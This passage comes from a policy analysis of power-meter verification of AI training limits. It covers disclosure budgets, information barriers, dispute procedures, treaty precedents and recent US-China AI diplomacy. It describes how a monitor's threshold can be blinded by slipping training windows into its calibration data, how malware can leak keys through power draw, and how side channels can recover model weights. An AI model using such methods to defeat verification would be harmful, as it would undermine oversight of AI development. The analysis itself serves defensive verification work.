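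A green light proves only that the object passed the test. Some designs compare each warhead with a template, a measurement of one that both sides accept as genuine, and the hard part is showing that the template item is authentic. Kimpson likens these designs to his method for checking declared work, which relies on reference recordings of that work. In one test, he added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. Those 90 seconds made the monitor miss every window of the best-hidden training run, and it raised no alarm on honest work. It still flagged more than 99% of the windows of undisguised training, so testing it that way would not have exposed the fault.

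A monitor blinded in this way would keep reporting "no violation" from behind an information barrier, just as it would at an honest site. Kimpson therefore recommends test jobs that resemble declared work as closely as hidden training would. These tests needn't reveal anything about the lab, because the verifier can supply the job.

### A disclosure budget

The two sides could agree on a disclosure budget, a limit on how much information about power use may leave the site. Kimpson's probe on one GPU took 199,808 16-bit readings a second, or about 3.2 million bits a second. A facility meter that takes 20 16-bit readings a second produces 320 bits a second. If the meter's computer stays behind an information barrier and reports one yes or no every five minutes, 288 bits leave the site each day, and if it reports once a day, one bit does.

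| What leaves the site | Amount | What a collector could learn | What inspectors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings from a probe on one GPU | 3.2 Mbit/s | Kind of work, phases of each training step, possibly details of the model | Nothing |
| Summary of each five seconds from the probe | 80 bit/s | Kind of work | Tests that need other details |
| All readings from a facility meter | 320 bit/s | Power level, dates, cadence | Detail of single chips |
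| One verdict every five minutes | 288 bits a day | When the site ran flagged work | Energy totals, strength of the evidence, any new test |
| One verdict a day | 1 bit a day | Which days had flagged work | The timing within the day as well |

The probe's full output is the hardest to justify revealing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical side channels to recover a network's design and weights, and to reconstruct users' text from the way a model distributes work among its specialised parts. A current clamp may reveal less than the sensors in those attacks, but a lab has no reason to take that risk. Inspectors also don't need everything the probe records. Kimpson's monitor reduces each five-second window to 25 numbers that do not depend on the size of the current. At 16 bits each, they amount to 80 bits a second, one forty-thousandth of the probe's full output.

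Reporting verdicts instead of a facility meter's readings weakens detection less than one might expect, because the device still analyses the full readings inside the barrier. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the test that accumulates evidence over a day uses how far each five-minute window stands out. A device could run that test internally and report only the result. If inspectors received 288 separate verdicts instead, they could only count the alarms. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a counting rule, which kept false alarms rare but caught fewer disguised runs. A single one-bit verdict each day from the accumulating test could therefore catch more disguised runs than a count of 288 one-bit verdicts.

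The number of bits a device reports does not measure how sensitive they are. It takes about 16 bits to give the start and end dates of one training run within a year. A device that reported one bit a day, indicating whether training was running, would reveal those dates.

The choice of question therefore matters more than the size of the budget. Under a complete ban on training, the device could report whether any training is running. The result for an honest site would always be "no", apart from false alarms, and a collector would learn almost nothing. Under a compute limit that permits smaller runs, the same report would reveal the lab's schedule without proving a breach. The device would have to report whether total compute had passed the limit, and the result for an honest lab would again always be "no". But a power meter bounds compute only loosely, so the question that best protects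 the lab is the hardest to answer from power readings.

A data exchange designed to protect some secrets may reveal others. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that operators send the grid only their planned power use and the periods in which training may pause to save a checkpoint. This lets the grid operator prepare for sudden drops in load without learning anything about the models. However, a spy who obtained the list of checkpoint periods would know about a training run in advance.

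### When an alarm is disputed

Suppose the device reports a violation as a single bit, and the operator plausibly blames an overnight batch of legitimate work whose power use followed a rhythm like that of training. The inspectors don't know when the pattern appeared, how strong it was or what it looked like. They can believe the operator or accuse it, but they have no data to check its explanation.

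Disputes would be fairly common. If 50 honest sites used the day-long test and restarted it every day, its simulated rate of three false alarms in 2,000 days would produce about 27 false alarms a year across all sites, though the simulations are compatible with anything from 9 to 80. Over time, inspectors might stop taking alarms seriously, or honest operators might tire of defending themselves.

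*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines secure processors that would check the work of AI chips, considers how a developer could dispute a false alarm without revealing its real workload. The developer could reproduce the alarm with a different, permitted workload. This would prove that the device can raise false alarms, but not that the original alarm was false. A cheating operator could also collect such examples in advance to use as excuses.

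If the device kept the disputed readings, it could compare them with the operator's demonstration inside the barrier and report whether the two matched, which would reveal one more bit. Even a match would not show that a job is permitted if the job performs every step of training. The parties might then have to re-run the work in what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a mutually trusted data center, one that all sides believe will not leak the workload.

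### Keeping the raw readings on site

The readings could stay at the site, sealed by both sides. A facility meter at 320 bits a second fills about 3.5 megabytes a day, or 1.3 gigabytes a year, so a memory card in a safe could hold years of data. If an alarm led to a dispute, the parties could open only the five minutes in question, or 12 kilobytes of data. To make this possible, the device would have to record the times of its alarms under the same seals. Otherwise the parties would have to open the whole day's readings.

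The operator could probably keep only the most recent days of data from probes on the chips, because each probe would produce about 35 gigabytes a day, or some 345 terabytes for 10,000 GPUs.

The safe could have a lock for each side, or the device could encrypt the readings with a key split between the two sides, so that neither could read them alone. The operator could still destroy or replace the card. To guard against replacement, the device could send the verifier a 256-bit hash of each day's readings, which would not match an altered record. This would add 256 bits to a one-bit verdict, but the operator could check the hash against its own copy of the readings. The two sides would also need a rule for a missing card, such as treating the period it covered as time spent on forbidden training.

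Storing recordings on site is an established practice. Baker and colleagues suggest security cameras for AI data centers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can be tamper-evident and checked on site. UNSCOM at first used a similar arrangement, in which inspectors collected tapes. Radio relays later gave it a nearly live view of distant sites, but they also brought more foreign equipment into Iraq and, if Gellman's sources were right, gave American intelligence a place to hide its antennas.

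The parties could also release the full record after a delay of, say, a year, when the dates of a training run are worth less to a rival, particularly if the lab has already released the model. But the site with 100,000 H100s described earlier, which would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, could complete a dozen forbidden runs before the first record was opened. Delayed release therefore works only as a check on the daily verdicts. Inspectors could apply newer detectors to old readings to find out whether the device had missed something, and an operator tempted to cheat would have to consider that future detectors might expose it.

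### How much leakage to tolerate

No meter would be acceptable if it had to leak nothing, and some researchers argue for a looser standard. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, makes this argument for a related problem, in which an operator tries to smuggle data past devices that monitor a data center's network traffic by using radio, sound, cooling water or power cables. Blocking every such channel completely would be very expensive. Limiting the total to a few thousand bits a second with metal enclosures, filters, jammers and unannounced inspections would be much cheaper. The study estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored machines.

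The justification is that a channel this slow is of little use for cheating. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 560 billion bits, so smuggling it out at 5,000 bits a second would take about three and a half years. Chips in different buildings also couldn't exchange gradients fast enough to train in sync. The proposal rests on a three-week literature survey, and MIRI recommends that parties to an agreement first build a prototype and try to defeat it.

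A facility meter's readings are far too slow to carry model weights out of a lab, as calculated earlier. But a probe on one GPU, with its full output of 3.2 million bits a second, would transmit 560 billion bits in about two days, so the rate alone would no longer protect the weights.

A meter's readings also carry less information than their format suggests. MIRI relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most a channel can carry in bits a second:

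C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies and S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power. A meter that takes 20 readings a second covers about 10 Hz. With the values in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the typical swing from training is about 30 times the meter's noise, so S/N is about 900 and C is about 98 bits a second. The rest of the 320 bits is mostly noise. The meter could therefore round its readings and give away less. Nobody knows how far rounding could go before detection suffered, because the simulated meter did not round at all.

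But an encryption key is small enough to leak through a meter's raw readings in seconds if something in the building can encode it in the power draw. MIRI cites an experiment in which software alone sent 1,000 bits a second along a power line by varying a processor's load. A spy who had planted malware in a lab could use the same method to signal to an accomplice among the inspectors, with the untampered meter as the receiver. If the inspectors received only a verdict every five minutes, sending a 256-bit key would take about 21 hours and set off alarms that the operator would notice. With a daily verdict, it would take 256 days.

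MIRI's argument also depends on deterrence. An operator that cheats loses if inspectors catch it once, so defenses that usually work may be enough. A lab protecting a secret has to stop every leak, because a single one is enough for the spy. A verifier can accept that an operator might smuggle a few thousand bits a second, but the lab has good reason to insist that the meter be able to leak far less.

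### Keeping AI sites apart from military ones

Inspectors can learn less by accident when a monitored site contains little besides AI work. If a company serves the armed forces from the same hall as its other customers, the meter's raw readings could show a surge in military computing before an operation. An agreement could require military work to run in separate buildings with their own power supply, which the meter would not measure.

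The Iraqi case suggests that distance between buildings is not enough. According to Gellman, the technicians placed some of the relay stations near important nodes of Iraq's military communications. A host state would therefore want to keep the verifier's equipment inside the AI site's fence, ban radio transmitters and send the verdicts over its own cables.

Separation leaves some sites that the verifier can't inspect, and a state could train a forbidden model at one of them. The parties could cap the total number of AI chips across all exempt sites. A separate cap for each site wouldn't be enough. At 40% of peak, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, an eighth of a 10^26 limit, so eight such sites training one model together would reach the limit in a year. Someone would also have to count the chips, either inside the military buildings or by tracking them from the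 factory. A state that wanted larger military clusters would have to allow some form of inspection or persuade its rivals to leave them unchecked.

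## Who should decide which goal prevails

A meter between the batteries and the chips gives a verifier its best early warning of forbidden training, but it also makes the lab's work less secret. When no arrangement satisfies both goals, someone has to choose between verification and secrecy. At present that choice falls to people working on other problems, such as security staff at the labs, engineers at electricity utilities, and legislators worried about household bills.

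### Who decides now

A lab's security staff decide which rooms to shield, which sensors to switch off and who may see the site's power data. American security guidance barely covers a site's total power draw, so each lab decides for itself whether to mask it. Nobody outside the lab checks whether masking would hinder an inspector.

Grid rules probably have more effect, because few large data centers can run without a grid connection. In September 2025 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the American and Canadian grids, sent grid companies recommendations on how to study, connect and operate very large loads. The companies had to report back but did not have to follow the advice. Texas had gone further in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which covers new loads of 75 MW or more. Owners must disclose their backup generators, and the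 grid operator can cut power to these loads in an emergency. In Ireland, where data centers use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, the energy regulator decided in December 2025 that large new data centers must provide generators or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. Operators could also use this equipment to hide a training run.

A utility assesses a load where it connects to the grid, so an operator can satisfy a limit on power swings with either one battery for the whole building or capacitors inside every rack. A verifier would need one meter in the first case and about 500 for every 100 MW in the second. An engineer who picks the cheaper option therefore also affects, without knowing it, how many meters a future treaty would require. NVIDIA has built energy storage into the power supplies of its server racks since the GB300 generation of 2025, so many operators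 now get the second option by default.

Legislators have a say through energy reporting rules. According to *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the United States has no standard federal or state reporting requirement, so operators choose what to disclose. Utilities know a site's total load but not how it is split between computing and cooling. ARI wants Congress to have the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, collect separate figures for computing equipment, cooling, power sources and backup systems. A third party would anonymise the figures before publication.

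The separate figures would be valuable to a verifier, because uncertainty about cooling and electrical losses makes the electricity bill a rough check. The anonymised version would be useless, because a verifier has to know which site a figure belongs to. ARI also describes how xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits at its Colossus site in Tennessee before the site had its full grid connection. The public found out from flights that civil society groups paid for, so even a very large site can generate power without regulators noticing.

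The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use once a year to a European database. The public sees only national and EU-wide totals, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. A yearly total reveals little about when a site used the power. The example site that trained at 89.5 MW for 90 days and idled at 20 MW for the rest of the year would report about 325 GWh, the same as a site that served users at a steady 37 MW.

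The EU's AI Act comes closer to what a verifier needs. Developers of general-purpose models must document how much computation went into training and how much energy the model used, and must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations. Officials can check the two figures against each other. According to the A100 measurements described earlier, 10^25 operations in 16-bit format take at least 3 GWh, so officials could question a developer that reported using only 1 GWh for such a run. But a developer could easily invent two figures that agree, and neither figure comes from an independent meter.

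China's Energy Conservation Law requires organizations that use energy equivalent to at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year to file an annual report with the authorities. That is about 81 GWh of electricity at the official conversion rate, or an average of 9 MW, so any large AI site would have to file. The government also set a target for new data centers in its national computing hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Wind and solar power fluctuate, so the target gives operators another reason to install storage.

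None of these reports includes power readings frequent enough to show how often training iterations occur. Legislators have in effect let the labs decide whether to reveal that information, probably because they were thinking about electricity and not training runs.

### Five possible deciders

A deliberate decision would settle whether a verifier may install a meter between the chips and the masking equipment, and which of the meter's readings may leave the data center.

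A lab's engineers know best where the batteries are, which halls run secret projects and what a rival could learn from a given reading. The lab is also harmed if a secret leaks, and it can decide within days. But an operator that is breaking the agreement would ask for secrecy in the same words as an honest one. Even an honest lab bears the whole burden of a meter on its own cable, while everyone benefits from a working agreement. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. They also point out that companies routinely open confidential records to financial auditors and prospective buyers under strict terms. Labs could therefore live with inspection too, but that is no reason to let them decide whether it happens, since companies listed on a stock exchange cannot refuse to have their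 accounts audited.

National security agencies know things nobody else does, such as which foreign services have broken into utilities and how good their sensors are. They can also judge how useful the other side's meter readings would be. But they are blamed for leaks and not for agreements that never happen, so they are likely to ask for more secrecy than the country needs. They also decide in private, which makes a mistaken refusal to disclose hard to correct.

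An agency that wants to read a rival's power meters has a motive to accept meters at home, since neither government would grant access without getting it in return. That motive weakens if one country's labs are well ahead. Russia objected to a similar imbalance in the New START talks on telemetry.

A civilian regulator could hear the labs, the utilities and the security agencies before deciding. In most democracies it would have to publish its reasons, and a company could challenge them in court. But its staff would know little about espionage, and writing its rules could take years.

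American practice under other treaties suggests that a regulator can manage its inexperience with secrets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles international safeguards at the civilian plants it licenses, and the Commerce Department hosts chemical weapons inspectors at private chemical plants. A regulator could also draw on outside specialists. Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors who disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between industry and audit work. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, would supervise them under government-approved standards. Regulation need not be slow, since European data centers had to file their first energy reports about a year after the EU adopted its directive. The larger obstacle in the United States is that no civilian regulator has the authority to inspect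 AI labs.

Ratification would hand the decision to legislators. In the United States a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, in the EU most important agreements need the European Parliament's consent, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties. American and European legislators answer to voters, and a treaty that both parties voted for is harder for the next government to disown. But legislators get a finished text, and few of them understand power metering. They are also slow. The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1998, and the agreement entered into force in 2009. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty banning nuclear tests, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

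Agreement on AI would be hard to reach in Washington. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress after the Shenzhen summit in November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. President Trump told the summit's hosts and guests that the technology was "almost completely good". Congress would not have to wait for a treaty, however. It could set the terms for metering in advance through an ordinary law, which would need only simple majorities and the president's signature.

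A treaty body is the only option that would give both sides a say in the decision, and it could apply one standard to every site. But it would have to build its expertise from nothing, and after the spying accusations in Iraq, labs would worry about who worked for it. The current American government also rejects the idea in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote in September that dialogue on superintelligence "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

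A commission with only American and Chinese members would be a smaller step than global governance. The Cold War commission that handled telemetry complaints was also bilateral, though it could not rule against either government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter arrangement. A developer notifies its host government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the computing power checks the notification before granting access. The Board also considers verification hardware especially attractive where the parties cannot find an outsider they all trust. Hardware would reduce the number of judgements a treaty body had to make, but the parties would still have to agree on what the hardware should check.

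| Decider | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Best on its own site | Severe, since it may be the one cheating | To its owners | Days |
| Security agencies | Best on espionage | They want secrecy at home and access abroad | Mostly in private | Weeks or months |
| Civilian regulator | Has to be built or borrowed | Risk of closeness to industry | Published reasons, courts | A year or more |
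| Legislature | Low | Party politics | Elections, in democracies | Years for a treaty |
| Treaty body | Has to be built | Each member state favours its own side | To governments only | Years to set up |

### How existing treaties divide the decision

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection at any site in another member's territory. The inspected state may not refuse, but it may limit what the inspectors see, an arrangement called managed access. Under the convention's verification annex, the state may, for example, cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, and restrict sample tests to showing whether listed chemicals are present. It may also have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in some other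 way. The convention's Executive Council of 41 member states reviews the inspectors' report, which covers how far the state cooperated.

These rules would transfer to a data center fairly easily. An operator could cover its racks, refuse any probe near a chip, and have inspectors pick which meters to examine. An operator that kept inspectors out of the hall would have to offer a substitute, such as a meter on the battery's cable. It is unknown how well managed access works in a hostile dispute, because no member appears ever to have requested one of these inspections. In the United States, the 1998 law that carries out the convention allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security.

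The International Atomic Energy Agency's model Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work. A state can influence how they inspect a site by asking for managed access to protect sensitive nuclear information, physical security or commercial secrets. But these arrangements must not prevent the agency from giving credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the site.

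The American version of the protocol has a national-security exclusion, so it does not apply where it would give inspectors access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to places or information associated with them. The American government alone decides which cases qualify. This does little to hinder the agency's work, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, and the inspectors are not there to show that the country has no weapons.

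Under a compute limit, the same national-security exclusion could defeat the agreement. The United States would be one of the two countries whose compliance mattered most, and its leading labs already work for the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the US government wanted to keep inspectors away, it could describe nearly any of these labs' large sites as associated with national security, and China could do the same for its own labs.

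The general protocol is therefore the better model for a compute agreement. The host state and the operator would choose how to protect their secrets, but neither could bargain away the verifier's minimum level of assurance. The agreement would need a list of exempt military sites, drawn up in advance, as well as the joint cap on chips at those sites. Within each country, the legislature could approve the minimum level of assurance when it ratified the agreement, and the security agencies could propose exempt sites up to the cap. A civilian regulator could host the inspections, and the lab could choose among the permitted methods.

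The verifier could still consider a substitute the operator offered inadequate, and a commission with equal numbers from each side would probably deadlock. The agreement could at least set a deadline, after which the verifier would report the refusal and its government would draw its own conclusions. The deadline would have to fall within days, because a very large site could exceed a compute limit within a month.

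### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials have not publicly discussed any of this. The two governments agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned beforehand that suspicion over intent, access, verification and security could undermine the talks. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two presidents set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

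The published accounts of these agreements from both countries do not mention verification, compute limits or power monitoring. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), which carries the Chinese state news agency's version, lists the dialogue and the channel without giving details of either. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two countries would have to tell each other.

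The November meeting in Shenzhen produced little more in writing. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the dialogue beforehand as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. Sharing test methods requires some openness, but neither side would have to prove anything to the other. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on human control of military decisions that Bessent announced afterwards.

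On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the White House gave no details of their content, timing or how the two countries would apply them. Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. If he did so, the American government would be the host state for almost every new site American labs built, which would make managed access simpler to arrange. The UN board warns that developers could otherwise escape some kinds of verification by renting computing power in another country.

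US-China relations over AI hardware are getting worse. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government trying to limit a rival's access to chips will not readily let that rival's inspectors near its own chips.

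The White House accord of September 2026 covers only American companies. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia promised to strengthen their internal oversight of AI. After a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would also publish a timetable by the end of December for technical controls that monitor how their models behave, including whether the models enter other computer systems in unexpected ways. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported these details in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which quotes the White House statement.

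The auditor's role is to check the safety of the companies' models. The announced commitments do not mention compute or electricity, and they give China no right to see the results. An auditor that already had access to a lab could still help later by confirming where the lab's batteries and meters were, and a foreign government might accept the auditor's drawings of the wiring as a starting point for its own inspection.

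Outside government, researchers from both countries have begun studying the subject. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, examine how the two countries could turn goals for AI into claims that each can check. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, is dated 24 November. They discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and recommend that the two sides develop the tools in a way that both can trust. They caution that some tools are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities.

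### Masks that come before a treaty

Operators are already installing power-smoothing equipment, before any treaty exists. If a treaty were negotiated in, say, 2030, most large sites would already have this equipment, and negotiators would start from the existing layout. The operator's government would treat any new meter behind the equipment as a concession and expect something in return.

Simpler verification tools will be available first, which makes this worse. The UN board expects that sophisticated verification inside the chips would take a few years to develop and install widely. The most optimistic experts it cites think it could reach production with two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think production is impossible. An early agreement would therefore have to rely on simpler tools such as meters, in buildings not designed for them.

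The default may not last. Labs replace their chips every few years, and each new generation draws more power per rack, so operators often have to rebuild the electrical supply as well. Any storage inside the old racks would be removed with them. A battery that serves a whole building may stay for a decade or more, but it is easier to meter. Even so, an agreement that had to wait for the next generation of racks would not cover several years of training.

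Operators could avoid much of the problem by building sealed metering points now, between the chips and any energy storage. Each would have an accessible length of cable with room for a clamp, a connection for measuring voltage, a housing with a tamper-evident seal, and a verified drawing of the surrounding wiring. No meter would be installed until an agreement called for one.

If the power capacity of AI data centers doubled every year and a treaty were signed in three years, sites built in the meantime would make up seven-eighths of all capacity at signing. A rule that operators adopted today would cover all of those sites, while one that came with the treaty would cover only what operators built afterwards.

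A lab could object that an empty housing on the cable would give a spy a convenient place to put a probe, so the lab would have to guard and inspect it like any other sensitive spot. But anyone who can reach the cable can already clamp a sensor onto it. A lab could also object that a regulator might start using the metering point without any treaty, for example to check energy reports. The law that mandates the housings could forbid this and require a later act of the legislature to open the seals.

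Metering is harder when storage is inside the racks, because each rack would need its own metering point. At the roughly 50 volts common in such racks, 200 kW is a direct current of about 4,000 amperes. Each point would need a sensor that can measure steady current, and the rack's manufacturer would have to leave space for it. NVIDIA could do this once for all its customers, whereas inspectors who came later would have to negotiate rack by rack.

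No government appears to have proposed requiring data centers to include a locked housing for a power meter behind the equipment that masks their power use, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost. A utility could make the housing a condition of connecting a large load, because engineers investigating an oscillation would want to know what the chips were doing. Dominion's engineers might have recognised the 0.40 Hz cycle in Virginia sooner with a reading from behind the customer's equipment. But a utility that could open the housing itself would hold the records that spies most want to steal, so it should be able to require the housing but not open it. An unopened housing gives away nothing, so a lab that masks its power use only against espionage would have little reason to object. A lab that refused to build one would have to explain why several years before anyone asked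 to use it.
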